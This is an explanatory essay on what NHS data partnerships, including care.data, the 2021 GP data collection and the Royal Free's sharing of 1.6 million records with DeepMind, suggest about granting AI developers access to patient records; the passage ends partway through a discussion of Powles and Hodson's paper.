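# What public health data partnerships teach about giving AI developers access to sensitive data

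## Patient records, consent and what AI developers ask for

In a health data partnership, a public body that holds patient records lets another organisation, such as a university, drug company or technology firm, use them. England's National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that treats almost everyone in the country, has more than a decade of experience with these partnerships, much of it bad. Some schemes collapsed, some broke the law, and some lost the public's support. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the holders of sensitive records for similar access, to train models on the records or test models against them.

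These requests differ in what the developer receives and what leaves the hospital. Suppose a hospital holds 200,000 chest X-rays and the diagnoses that followed. *Training access* is permission to use data to set the parameters of an AI model, the internal numbers that determine its output. The hospital might send the developer a copy of the X-rays, or let the developer's software train on the hospital's own computers. If the developer keeps the trained model, it can sell it and build on it, and a patient who objects a year later cannot easily have their X-ray's influence removed.

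*Evaluation access* is permission to test a finished model on data that wasn't used to train it. The hospital can run the model on the X-rays, compare its output with the diagnoses and send back scores, such as the share of tumours the model missed, so the developer need not see any records. But a developer may also ask to look at the cases its model got wrong, and if it then adjusts the model on those cases, it has in effect had training access.

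### Who holds the records

According to *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from the Department of Health and Social Care, most patients do not yet have a full history that any NHS doctor can see, though many people assume they do. GPs and hospitals keep separate records, on systems that often do not connect. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, also collects data on matters such as waiting times and hospital prescribing, under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which lets it require health bodies to hand over data. A developer can therefore approach a GP practice, a hospital or NHS England for records, and a different person has the power to refuse in each case.

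Ministers want to change this. Their Health Bill would create one record per patient for use in treatment and move NHS England's data powers to the health secretary. The bill was still unfinished on 1 December, according to PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it from the start* (2026). It would replace the words "collection" and "analysis" with the broader "processing", partly to give flexibility for future uses of AI, according to DHSC's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet on data functions. The bill opens no new legal gateway for research or planning. Understanding Patient Data, a group that studies public attitudes to health records, still expects the single record to raise worries about AI and commercial access, because it would become such a large source of linked data.

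### Two bodies of law

Anyone who uses identifiable patient records has to satisfy two separate bodies of law. Data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018, covers information about identifiable living people. The common-law duty of confidentiality comes from court decisions rather than statute, as the UK Caldicott Guardian Council's *The common law duty of confidentiality* explains, and it changes as courts decide new cases. When a patient tells a doctor something in confidence, nobody may pass it on without the patient's consent or some other legal justification. The duty continues after the patient dies, and the NHS's *Common law duty of confidentiality* warns developers that they cannot receive the record of someone who died without consenting unless another legal basis applies.

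"Consent" means different things under the common law duty of confidentiality and UK GDPR, which causes confusion. Under the common law, consent can be implied. A patient whom a GP refers to a hospital expects the hospital to read the referral letter, so nobody has to ask. UK GDPR does not recognise implied consent, and NHS England's *Consent and confidential patient information* repeats the Information Commissioner's strong recommendation that health bodies should not rely on GDPR consent at all. Someone who needs treatment is hardly free to refuse the record-keeping that comes with it. Health bodies usually rely on other grounds, such as a task in the public interest. A hospital may therefore need a patient's consent to satisfy the duty of confidentiality while relying on a different legal basis under UK GDPR.

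Data protection law also divides organisations by role. A *data controller* decides why and how personal data are used and is legally responsible for that use. A *data processor* handles personal data only on a controller's instructions. *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, an essay by a trainee GP (Ali, 2026), explains that GP practices are the controllers of their patients' records, and the IT suppliers that store those records are processors. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, distinguishes the two roles by who determines the purposes of the processing, and the label in the contract does not settle the question. Its guidance, *A guide to controllers and processors*, treats commercial gain from the processing, beyond a fee for services, as a sign of a controller, and lack of interest in the end result as a sign of a processor.

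By those criteria, a company that trains its own product on hospital records looks much more like a controller than a processor, whatever the paperwork calls it. A company that tests its own model is harder to classify, because the hospital may run the whole test but the developer has an interest in the result.

Who will be the controller of the new single patient record is in dispute. The trade paper Pulse reported that NHS England had said it would not be "appropriate" for GPs to fill that role. The law firm Hempsons writes in *Single patient record* that many expected the government to make itself the controller and reduce providers to processors, but that in its view the published bill does not do this.

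The other important distinction is between direct care and secondary use. *Direct care* is the use of a patient's record to treat that patient. *Secondary use* is the use of records for anything else, such as research, planning or product development. Implied consent covers direct care, and NHS England extends it only to local clinical audit, in which staff check the quality of care they themselves gave. Training a model on past patients' records is secondary use, even if the model will later help people with the same disease, because the training doesn't contribute to those past patients' own treatment. Most evaluation is also secondary use, though a clinical team that checks a tool on its own patients may be doing something close to audit.

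### Four routes to lawful secondary use

*Explicit consent* is the most straightforward route. The patient makes a clear and specific statement in writing, aloud or in sign language. The consent is valid only if the patient understood the request, had the capacity to decide and was under no pressure. This works well for studies that recruit volunteers, but badly for millions of existing records. Consent for AI is also difficult because the developer may not know, when asking for it, everything the finished model will do.

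Under an *opt-out scheme backed by statute*, Parliament gives a public body the power to collect records, and the body uses them unless the patient objects. The 2012 Act empowered a national data body to take identifiable information from GP practices, whose NHS contracts obliged them to supply it for every patient who had not opted out. Patients in England now have two opt-outs. They register the older one, often called Type 1, with their GP practice, and it stops their GP record from leaving the practice for secondary uses. With the national data opt-out, which began on 25 May 2018, patients ask the whole health and care system not to share their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care. The campaign group medConfidential reported in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that 5.6% of patients (3.46 million people) had the national opt-out in March 2025 and 3.3% (2 million) had the GP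 one.

Approval to use patient records without consent rests on section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. It allows the health secretary to make regulations that set aside the duty of confidentiality for "medical purposes", which include medical research and the management of health services. The regulations may not require the use of confidential information if another way of achieving the purpose is reasonably practicable, given the cost and the technology available. A developer of a diagnostic model could plausibly call its work medical research, but that claim would be harder to make for a developer that wanted clinical notes to make a general-purpose chatbot more fluent.

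Applicants go to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, a panel of professional and lay members, which considers whether the public interest justifies the breach of confidentiality. The panel advises, but others make the decision. According to the Health Research Authority's *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, the authority itself decides on research, the health secretary on other purposes, and NHS England on releases of its own data. Approval lifts only the duty of confidentiality. The authority's *GDPR and use of confidential patient information without consent* reminds researchers that they still need a basis in data protection law, and that the panel expects them to notify patients and let them opt out. The national opt-out also applies. The panel also wants applicants to ask a group of patients or members of the public specifically about using the data without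 consent. An unsigned case study, *How can we ensure public data is shared in the public interest?*, describes the panel sending researchers back to do more of this consultation.

*De-identification* is meant to avoid the problem by stripping names and other direct identifiers from records, though the records may still be traceable to a person. SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* summarises the regulator's position. If nobody could reasonably work out who the people are, the data count as anonymous and data protection law no longer applies. If the holder has only replaced names with codes, and someone with additional information could reverse the change, the data are pseudonymised and the law still applies.

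Whether a record is identifiable depends partly on who holds it. Under section 251, patient information is confidential if its holder could work out the person's identity from it, either alone or combined with other information the holder has or is likely to get. That other information can be slight. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that in March 2026 a Guardian reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses in a research dataset without names, using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. The volunteer had supplied those details willingly, and Sir Rory Collins, chief executive of UK Biobank, the research project that gathered the data, replied that he had no evidence of any participant being unwillingly identified. But many people have a colleague or former spouse who might know as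 much about them.

### When lawful is not enough

For years NHS bodies preferred the safest of these routes, telling researchers to get consent or anonymise the data. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences complained that this held back useful research, and that patients would happily accept more than these bodies allowed. The point about patients concerned what researchers now call a *social licence*, which is society's tacit permission for an activity. Society can withhold it even when the activity is legal.

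In *The social licence for research*, Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) trace the idea of a social licence to two sources. The sociologist Everett Hughes used "licence" for the permission society grants an occupation to do things others may not. Writers on corporate responsibility applied the term to industries such as Australian mining, where a company can obey every regulation and still face costly delay because the public disapproves. Carter and colleagues apply the idea to care.data, a plan to extract GP records nationally. The plan was lawful, but NHS England suspended it in February 2014, within weeks of starting to publicise it, while patients and GPs were unsure who would get the data and why.

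Carter and colleagues argue persuasively that people who join a medical study seldom weigh the details of the consent form. They judge by who is asking, whether the purpose seems decent and whether anyone is likely to exploit them. Most evidence of public support for research came from people who had agreed to a particular study, often about an illness they cared about, so planners had little reason to assume that this goodwill would extend to a scheme that enrolled everyone by default. Carter and colleagues propose three conditions for a social licence: reciprocity, non-exploitation and service of the public good. They do not rule out commercial benefit, as long as someone can hold the users of the data to account.

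The concept of a social licence can become circular. If the only evidence that a scheme lacked one is that it failed, the missing licence doesn't explain the failure. A more useful concept is *public legitimacy*, which means that the people and professionals affected by a data use accept it, as distinct from its being legal. Outsiders can assess legitimacy by checking whether patients stayed in, whether doctors cooperated, what regulators found, and whether the programme survived.

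Opt-out figures need careful reading, although ministers treat them as the strongest of this evidence. In an August 2026 letter, the health minister James Frith linked mistrust of Palantir, an American supplier of NHS software, to patients' willingness to share data, and reported about 60,000 new opt-outs in four months, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (2026). Frith also wrote that an attempt to collect GP records in 2021 pushed the national opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. medConfidential puts the starting rate at 2.2%, which is probably closer, since official statistics already showed 1.6 million opt-outs in July 2018, nearly 3% of the population.

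A low opt-out rate is also weak evidence that patients are content. Around 20% of people tell pollsters they have opted out, several times the number who have, and medConfidential cites polling in which close to half say they would opt out once someone explains the current rules. Not every opt-out is a protest, either. In Understanding Patient Data's survey, *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64% of those who had opted out were confident that the NHS has strong protections for their data, compared with an average of 52%. Some of these respondents had probably not opted out, given how many people are mistaken about their own status. A sudden rise in opt-outs after an announcement is therefore more informative than the rate itself.

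Doctors' cooperation matters because GPs, as data controllers, can often decline to share records. Regulators' findings mostly concern legality, but an adverse finding gives patients and doctors a reason to withdraw. Whether a programme survives is, on its own, the poorest guide of the four, because a programme that is expensive to cancel can continue after losing public support.

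## care.data and the 2021 attempt to collect GP records

care.data went badly by any of those measures. More than a million patients objected, GPs resisted, the Information Commissioner rejected the first plan for publicising it, and the programme closed in 2016 without collecting records nationally.

### The scheme and its suspension

Under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, NHS England could direct a new body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), to collect GP records. Presser, Hruskova and colleagues explain in *Care.data and access to UK health records* that GPs were then legally required to hand over records they also had a legal duty to keep secure. GPs also had to tell patients about the scheme, but were given no extra time or money to do so.

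Each month HSCIC would take patients' diagnoses, prescriptions, vaccinations, referrals and measurements such as blood pressure, along with their date of birth, postcode, NHS number and gender. It would leave out handwritten notes and some sensitive items, such as HIV status and abortions, and link the rest to hospital records. Universities, drug companies, think tanks and other private firms could apply to buy the linked data, usually with codes in place of the identifiers.

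Companies had been able to get hospital data in this way since the late 1990s, according to *What actually happened with care.data?*, a chronology by medConfidential, which persistently opposed the scheme. But nobody had put GP records into a central database for such uses before.

NHS England gave the scheme six aims: to support patients' choice, advance "customer services", promote transparency, improve outcomes, increase accountability, and help the economy grow by making England the first choice of leading researchers who study health services. The first five concern the running of the NHS, but a patient could reasonably wonder why the sixth required their GP record.

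In summer 2013 NHS England planned to tell patients about the scheme with a poster in GP surgeries. The Information Commissioner said that a poster would not meet the legal requirement to inform people fairly. The NHS had written to each patient about an earlier and much smaller shared record, but for care.data NHS England chose to send an unaddressed leaflet to every household. The leaflet, "Better information means better care", mentioned care.data only when directing readers to a website, and it came without an opt-out form. It described the benefits of sharing data but none of the risks, although HSCIC had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. People who had opted out of junk mail did not receive the leaflet. medConfidential cites polling, taken after the deliveries should have finished, in which only 30% of the public had any idea that the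 scheme existed.

medConfidential says officials assured the public that GP data would be as safe as existing hospital data and that insurers would never use it. Within 48 hours, insurers' actuaries, who calculate the risks behind insurance policies, published a report based on hospital data from HSCIC's predecessor. According to Presser and colleagues, HSCIC confirmed in 2014 that drug and insurance companies had been buying patient information for years. The comparison with hospital data, meant to reassure patients, now gave them reason to worry. In February 2014 NHS England suspended the programme for six months, and the national collection never started.

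### Repairs, opt-outs and closure

The government tried to repair the scheme. Sir Nick Partridge, a non-executive director of HSCIC, reviewed its past data releases, and HSCIC began to publish a register of new ones. In the Care Act 2014, Parliament allowed HSCIC to release data only for the provision of care or "the promotion of health". medConfidential complains, with some reason, that nobody has established what the second purpose excludes. NHS England chose four areas to pilot the scheme: Leeds, Somerset, West Hampshire, and Blackburn with Darwen. It also drafted a letter to every patient, with a booklet and an opt-out form, which it should probably have sent in the first place.

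In November 2014 the health secretary created the post of National Data Guardian, an independent official who advises on the use of health and care data in England. The first Guardian was Dame Fiona Caldicott, a psychiatrist who had already led two reviews of patient confidentiality. The post had no basis in statute until Parliament passed an Act in 2018.

Patients could object to care.data in two ways, using one form they gave to their GP practice. A Type 1 objection kept the record inside the practice. A Type 2 objection let HSCIC collect identifiable information but stopped it passing that information on. By May 2016, GP systems held 1,461,877 Type 1 codes, equivalent to 2.59% of patients, and 1,228,832 people (2.2%) had a Type 2 objection, according to medConfidential's compilation of official figures. The Type 1 figure may not be a count of people, because NHS Digital's *Care Information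 Choices* counts how many times the code occurs in GP records.

For about two years, HSCIC had no working way to apply Type 2 objections and continued to release data about patients who had objected. It started to honour the objections only in April 2016, after the Information Commissioner intervened.

In September 2015, two days after the pilots were due to begin, the government announced that Caldicott would review consent and opt-outs. The review was due in January 2016 but came out in July, the same month the government closed care.data. Caldicott recommended replacing the two objections with a single national opt-out, which would have been simpler. But the review also recommended that this opt-out should not apply to data that the law requires organisations to supply. Because care.data had relied on such a requirement, a patient with only the new opt-out could not have kept their record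 out of the programme.

In *Type 1 objections and the National Data Opt-Out* (2019), the Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body, warned that withdrawing Type 1 objections and then starting new collections would risk "considerable professional and public protest". The protest came in 2021, even though ministers had not yet withdrawn the Type 1 objection.

### Was it only bad communication?

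Carter and colleagues give three reasons why care.data lacked a social licence: weak grounds for trust, a break with what patients expect of their GP, and doubt that the scheme served the public.

A consent form reassures study volunteers even if they barely read it, because it suggests that somebody is following rules. Under care.data, patients instead received a leaflet that looked like advertising, and they had few chances to influence the plan.

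Patients tell their GP things on the understanding that the information stays with those who treat them. A monthly transfer to a national body changes that arrangement, and some patients may say less as a result. People who support research expect it to improve other patients' care, but one aim of collecting the data was economic growth, and the rules on who could have it were vague, so it was easy to suspect that someone would make money from it.

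The rival explanation is that the scheme was sound and NHS England explained it badly. Presser and colleagues lean partly towards this view, putting management and communications first among the programme's problems, but they also criticise its privacy protections, opt-out system and rules for buyers. Plenty of evidence supports this explanation. The leaflet was dreadful, and most people didn't know the scheme existed.

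But better publicity would not have removed the main concerns. An honest leaflet would have had to disclose that insurers had already obtained hospital data, that companies could apply for the new data, and that HSCIC could not yet act on one of the two objections patients could register. medConfidential cites 2014 polling in which around 40% of people said they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the rules. People who say this to a pollster often do nothing about it, so the actual opt-out rate would have been much lower. Still, the polling suggests that a lack of information was not the only problem.

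In 2020 the NHS began to collect GP records for work on Covid-19 without writing to every patient. medConfidential itself says the collection was largely uncontroversial at the time, and the number of national opt-outs fell slightly. So a large collection of GP records with modest publicity does not always provoke a backlash. The emergency made people more tolerant, but unlike care.data, which had six purposes, the collection also had a single purpose that anyone could understand.

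Carter and colleagues published their account in January 2015, before the pilots and the closure, and reasoned from earlier studies of research volunteers. They did not survey people who had opted out of care.data, so their paper does not establish which of the three causes mattered most. The evidence on GPs is suggestive. Presser and colleagues report that three-quarters of GPs supported a switch to asking patients' permission first. Years of commercial access to hospital data had also caused much less trouble, though hardly anyone had known about it.

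Poor communication probably explains why people became angry so suddenly, within a few weeks in early 2014, but they were angry about the design of the scheme, especially who could get the data and for what. Carter and colleagues point to Scotland, where researchers and officials worked within existing law and consulted the public before settling the rules. They then chose between consent, anonymisation and official authorisation for each project, according to its risks. That approach is slower, but it lets people influence the important decisions before they are final.

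### General Practice Data for Planning and Research

HSCIC became NHS Digital in 2016 and kept its powers to collect data. On 12 May 2021 it launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR), which would collect coded information from the GP record of every living patient in England, including children, and of anyone who died after the collection began, as Full Fact explained in *What's happening with your NHS data?* (2021).

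The 2021 scheme was better designed than care.data in some respects. GPs' software suppliers would replace identifiers with codes before the data left the practice, and a panel with members from the doctors' organisations would help scrutinise requests. Understanding Patient Data (2021) thought the system was imperfect but better than the existing one. Others worried about its breadth. Previously, NHS Digital had to justify each collection of GP data separately, with a purpose and specification for each. medConfidential's *Collecting GP data* (2021) asked what would replace those checks once NHS Digital collected everything first and decided how to use it later.

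The 2021 collection failed because of its timetable. Patients who wanted to keep their records out had to register a Type 1 opt-out by 23 June, six weeks after the launch and during the pandemic, and NHS Digital did not write to tell them. Anyone who missed the deadline could stop later transfers but could not withdraw data that had already been transferred.

Patients opted out at a far higher rate than they had under care.data. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,339,862 new national opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June 2021. The total rose from 1,683,420 people (2.77% of registered patients) to 3,023,282 (4.97%), and the rate reached 5.39% by November. These figures also settle the dispute over the starting point, which was higher than either James Frith or medConfidential said.

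The opt-out rate rose most steeply among people in their forties, more than doubling to 6.04%. Women opted out more than men. The rate more than tripled in Leicester, and by the end of June local rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between opt-outs and deprivation.

Most of these people had probably chosen the wrong opt-out for keeping their records with their GP. Those who opted out on the NHS website in June 2021 registered the national data opt-out, which did not stop NHS Digital from collecting GP records, because the law required practices to supply them. Only the Type 1 opt-out prevented collection. medConfidential blames NHS England for giving the national opt-out much more prominence.

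Ministers postponed the start from summer to 1 September, and then gave up on a date. On 19 July the health minister Jo Churchill wrote to every GP in England. In *GP Data for Planning and Research* (2021), Churchill withdrew the legal notice for the collection and promised that it would begin only when four conditions were in place:

- NHS Digital could delete data it had already collected if the patient later opted out.
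- The backlog of opt-outs had gone.
- Researchers would analyse the data inside a secure NHS environment.
- A publicity campaign had made patients more aware of the scheme.

Churchill also delayed the plan to abolish Type 1 opt-outs by at least a year, and promised that the doctors' organisations and the National Data Guardian would have to be satisfied with the secure environment first.

Which?'s *NHS patient data sharing* (2021) attributed the delay largely to poor publicity. Only one of the four conditions concerned publicity, which suggests that ministers had concluded otherwise. The other three changed what would happen to the data or to the people who objected. None of the four narrowed the range of organisations that could apply, although that range had been one of the main complaints about care.data.

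### Do opt-outs damage research?

Ministers and researchers had a practical reason to fear the opt-outs, because missing records make a study less likely to detect a real effect. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study that uses the records of 10 million adults to look for a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With complete records, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do. At the present opt-out rate, the missing records make very little difference to a study of this size, though they matter more for small groups of patients.

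Bias could do more harm. Suppose that people with anxiety are more likely to opt out, and so are people with a particular cancer. Researchers who analyse the remaining records may then find a link between anxiety and that cancer that doesn't exist. Nobody knows how often this happens, because opt-outs remove the records that researchers would need to check. medConfidential argues that opt-outs have no material effect because researchers would have published evidence of one, but this is too confident when the records needed to find that evidence are missing. Researchers who call the damage irrecoverable can't show that it is, either.

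### What each opt-out stops

Patients in England still have both opt-outs. The Type 1 opt-out is a code in the GP record and affects only that record. The national data opt-out replaced the Type 2 objection in May 2018, and NHS Digital automatically converted existing Type 2 objections. It is stored in a central NHS system, which every health and care organisation is supposed to check before releasing confidential information for research or planning. According to RCGP, as of 2019 a GP could not see whether a patient had a national data opt-out.

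| Use of the record | Does a Type 1 opt-out stop it? | Does the national opt-out stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England collects the GP record under its legal powers | Yes, with a few exceptions | No |
| A hospital gives researchers confidential records without consent, under section 251 | No | Yes |
| A study that the patient has joined receives their GP record | Yes, in at least some cases | No |
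| A hospital sends NHS England records that the law requires | No | No |
| Researchers use anonymous data | No | No |
| Staff use the record to treat the patient | No | No |

The third row has caused trouble for research volunteers. In 2021, UK Biobank's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) FAQs* urged participants not to register a Type 1 opt-out, because it would stop their GP data from reaching the project they had volunteered for. It suggested the national opt-out to anyone who wanted to support only UK Biobank.

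Neither opt-out stops the uses in the last three rows, which are extensive. The law requires hospitals to send NHS England large amounts of data. In early 2026, petitioners asked for a clear opt-out from two national data systems. The government replied that the national opt-out did not apply to those systems because their uses of data support direct care, are a legal requirement or involve anonymised data (repetition.me reproduces the reply). The national opt-out also excludes the national registers of cancer, rare diseases and congenital anomalies, so patients who object must opt out of those separately (NHS England, *National data opt-out*).

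Few patients could be expected to work this out. In the latest wave of Understanding Patient Data's survey, 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out, and another 21% were unsure. NHS England concedes the system is complex and can be confusing.

Even the number of Type 1 opt-outs is uncertain. medConfidential puts it at 2 million in March 2025, after a rise of about a quarter in 2021. But RCGP gives 2,085,450 for March 2018, which would mean the rise had happened before GPDPR existed. The two figures may count different things, and according to Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*, a minister told Parliament in 2026 that nobody records the total centrally. medConfidential also found that fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of all Type 1 opt-outs, perhaps because some register the opt-out by default. The national figures are much more reliable evidence of what patients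 chose.

### Collecting GP records in 2026

GPDPR has never started. NHS England, which absorbed NHS Digital in 2023, still describes it as under development on NHS Digital's page *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*, last edited in February 2026. In October 2026, NHS England's home page invited patients to read about "our new way of collecting this data". The undated invitation probably refers to the stalled programme rather than a replacement.

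NHS England has found another use for GP data it already collects. The pandemic collection is still running, and until recently NHS England could use it only for purposes connected with Covid-19. NHS England's *GP data for Consented Research Service* describes a 2026 legal direction that also lets it pass a patient's GP data to an approved study, if the patient has first explicitly agreed to share their GP record with that study. Practices must supply the data to NHS England, because its *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* invokes the same 2012 Act that care.data relied on. So far the new use has attracted far less opposition than there was in 2014 or 2021.

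It doesn't help researchers who want the records of people who haven't volunteered. Some of these researchers use the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a government research service that gets data from practices that agree to take part. The Datalink honours both opt-outs, and its current licence and fees limit it to 35% of the UK population.

The government has meanwhile gone back to consultation, holding public discussions on health data from 2024 to 2026, including one round on what choices people should have. From April to September 2026 it consulted GPs and practice managers. NHS England's *Engagement with GP and Practice Managers* (2026) sets out the plan to survey 400 to 500 of them, have 110 debate the issues for eight hours each, and ask 40 to agree on recommendations. The National Data Guardian, now Dr Nicola Byrne, chairs the group that oversees the work.

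## The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In autumn 2015, while ministers were still trying to rescue care.data, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, gave DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients without telling the patients. DeepMind was an AI developer that Google had bought the year before. The two organisations used the records to test a smartphone app rather than to train a model, so the case is closer to evaluation access. The Information Commissioner later found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, even though the records were used only for testing.

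### The app and the agreement

The app, Streams, was for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that hospitals often catch too late. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) cites a figure of 40,000 deaths a year linked to the condition in the UK. A doctor at University College London had been working on a system to detect it sooner. When that project ended in 2015, the university and the Royal Free asked DeepMind to build something similar, according to *Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023), the High Court judgment on a later claim by patients.

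Doctors look for kidney injury by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys stop clearing it. In 2014 NHS England published a standard algorithm for spotting dangerous changes in creatinine levels. Streams ran this algorithm on new blood tests, and if it detected such a change, it sent an alert to a clinician's phone with the patient's earlier results and medical history. The method involved no machine learning, and Royal Free London describes it as a simple decision tree used across the NHS.

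Google UK and the Royal Free signed an eight-page agreement on 29 September 2015 that covered far more than kidneys. DeepMind could build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". The agreement did not rule out AI, and it also described a platform called Patient Rescue, which would offer data analysis to NHS hospitals generally. DeepMind publicly promised never to link the records to Google accounts or products, but Powles and Hodson found little or no legal backing for the promise.

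The hospital then sent DeepMind a bulk copy of past records and set up a live feed of new ones. Williams dates the bulk transfer to October 2015, while Powles and Hodson say the data began to flow on 18 November. The copy included the results of every blood test from the previous five years, records of admissions to critical care and to accident and emergency, and diagnoses of all kinds, including broken bones.

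Hardly anyone outside the two organisations had looked at the plan. The only external check was a self-assessment form on computer security, which some 1,500 organisations had used. It did not cover whether the transfer was justified. NHS officials approved DeepMind's form in December, after the transfer. Neither party consulted the Information Commissioner, the Confidentiality Advisory Group or the medical devices regulator beforehand.

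DeepMind announced Streams on 24 February 2016 without mentioning how many records the company held. Hodson, a journalist, revealed the scale in New Scientist on 29 April. The Royal Free then pointed out that patients could opt out, but this was little help to people whose records DeepMind had already held for months. Powles and Hodson contrast this with a shared record that hospitals around Bristol set up in 2015. Its organisers wrote to everyone in the area and explained how to opt out.

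### Why implied consent failed

The Royal Free had not asked patients for explicit consent, had no approval under section 251, and had not removed names from the records. It relied on implied consent, which covers only direct care. In July 2016 its medical director, Stephen Powis, set out the hospital's case to the National Data Guardian in *Request for information* (Royal Free Hospital, 2016).

The argument was that a doctor who uses Streams to treat a patient is giving direct care, and needs that patient's history to do it well. Someone who has had four kidney injuries in three years, or a transplant, needs different treatment from someone with no such history. Since nobody can predict who will arrive at the hospital next, the app must already hold everyone's records. On this account, DeepMind only stored and processed the records on the hospital's instructions.

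The first part is right, but "everyone" is a problem. Suppose a woman went to the Royal Free in 2011 with a broken wrist, recovered, and never returned. In 2015 she was not receiving care from the hospital or through the app, and she had no reason to expect her record to go to a company. Unlike a patient just referred by a GP, she had not asked for anything that required sharing her record, and she had never heard of Streams.

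Powles and Hodson estimate roughly that as many as five-sixths of inpatients may have had no direct care relationship involving the Streams app, because the Royal Free stated that kidney injury affects more than one in six. This is probably an overestimate, as they partly concede, because a patient whose blood test comes back normal has still benefited from the check. Their argument is much stronger for people who never had the test, had left the hospital's care or had died. They also observe that the hospital's reasoning would let DeepMind hold the record of every NHS patient in case one of them someday needed the app.

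They suggested fetching a patient's history only after that patient had the relevant blood test. The hospital told the Guardian that Streams could not have worked by processing data from existing NHS systems, and that a missing history could lead to avoidable harm.

DeepMind had a better reply. Every hospital's record system holds data on people who may never come back. Outside suppliers often run these systems, and nobody expects the hospital to delete those people's records. A fit 25-year-old with appendicitis can also develop kidney injury. It would be hard to say why Streams, when in daily use, should be treated differently from other record systems.

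 That defence has real force once doctors are relying on the app, but DeepMind received the records more than a year before they were.

Before Streams went into use in early 2017, the hospital tested a prototype on 13 days across December 2015, February 2016 and May 2016. In a letter to the Guardian, the Royal Free Hospital said that DeepMind had used the data only for direct care. It also said that clinicians would not rely on Streams for patient care until safety testing was complete. These statements cannot both be true of the test period, because if no doctor could act on the app's output, the app was not contributing to anyone's treatment.

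Powis also argued that NHS safety rules call for testing on live data before a hospital deploys a new system. That may well be true, but the need to test software does not mean that patients have agreed to the test, and it does not explain why the test needed 1.6 million records.

Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, rejected the hospital's position in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016). In her view, developing a technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. Implied consent also has to match what patients reasonably expect, and here it did not. She added in February 2017 that any help the app gave patients during testing would have been "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer". An AI developer who wants to test a diagnostic model on identifiable records would face the same objection.

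### The Information Commissioner's findings

The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled on 3 July 2017. The Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, set out eight principles, and the Royal Free's deal with DeepMind had breached four of them, according to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*:

- Organisations must process data fairly and lawfully. The hospital had not told patients enough, they would not have expected this use, and it had shown no proper legal basis for the testing.
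- Data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive. The hospital had not persuaded the Commissioner that a test needed 1.6 million records.
- Organisations must respect people's rights over their data. Patients who did not know about the transfer could not object to it.
- Data must be secure, which includes having a proper contract with any processor. The 2015 agreement did not control DeepMind's use of the records tightly enough.

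The last finding did not mean that anyone had leaked or stolen records. *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (Suleyman and King, 2017), DeepMind's response to the ruling, noted that the investigation had raised no issues about the data's safety or security.

Denham asked the hospital to sign an undertaking, a formal promise to change, but nobody told it to stop using Streams. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had to establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would meet its duty of confidentiality, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit.

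The Commissioner could have fined the Royal Free up to £500,000 but did not. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) argues that a fine would have been hard to justify. The Commissioner would have had to show a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and most patients had suffered no identifiable harm. A fine would also have moved money from a hospital to the Treasury.

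The Commissioner accepted that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind its processor. The 1998 Act placed its duties on controllers, so the Commissioner made no finding against DeepMind. Before the ruling, Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind decided so much about how to structure and analyse the data that it was arguably a joint controller, whatever the agreement called it. In an example from the regulator's own guidance, a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets that overall purpose, but the tracking company is more than a processor because it uses its own expertise to decide what data to collect and how to analyse it.

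The comparison is good but imperfect, since according to DeepMind the hospital's clinicians had chosen the dataset. A processor today would have less protection. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* noted that the GDPR, then a year away, would make processors liable as well.

Denham also drew lessons for other hospitals in the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*. The first was that they need not choose between privacy and innovation, because the Royal Free could have avoided its failings and still run the trial. The second was to assess the privacy risks early. The Royal Free did its assessment only after DeepMind had the data, too late to change much. The third was that hospitals should not process a huge dataset just because cloud computing makes it easy, particularly in a trial. The last was to know the law and follow it.

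### The dispute over Powles and Hodson's paper

Powles, a legal scholar, and Hodson published their paper in March 2017, before the ruling, and the Commissioner's findings confirmed much of what they had written about the legal basis. The ruling largely did not address their other complaints, which were about contracts and power.

They objected that the signed agreement allowed far more than DeepMind publicly said it would do, so patients had to rely on the company's assurances. Their evidence included a legally non-binding memorandum that the hospital and DeepMind signed in January 2016. It outlined a broad partnership, with projects to predict deaths and readmissions and to manage beds. The hospital hoped for "reputational gain" from working with such a prominent company. DeepMind wanted data for machine learning research and a place to test products.

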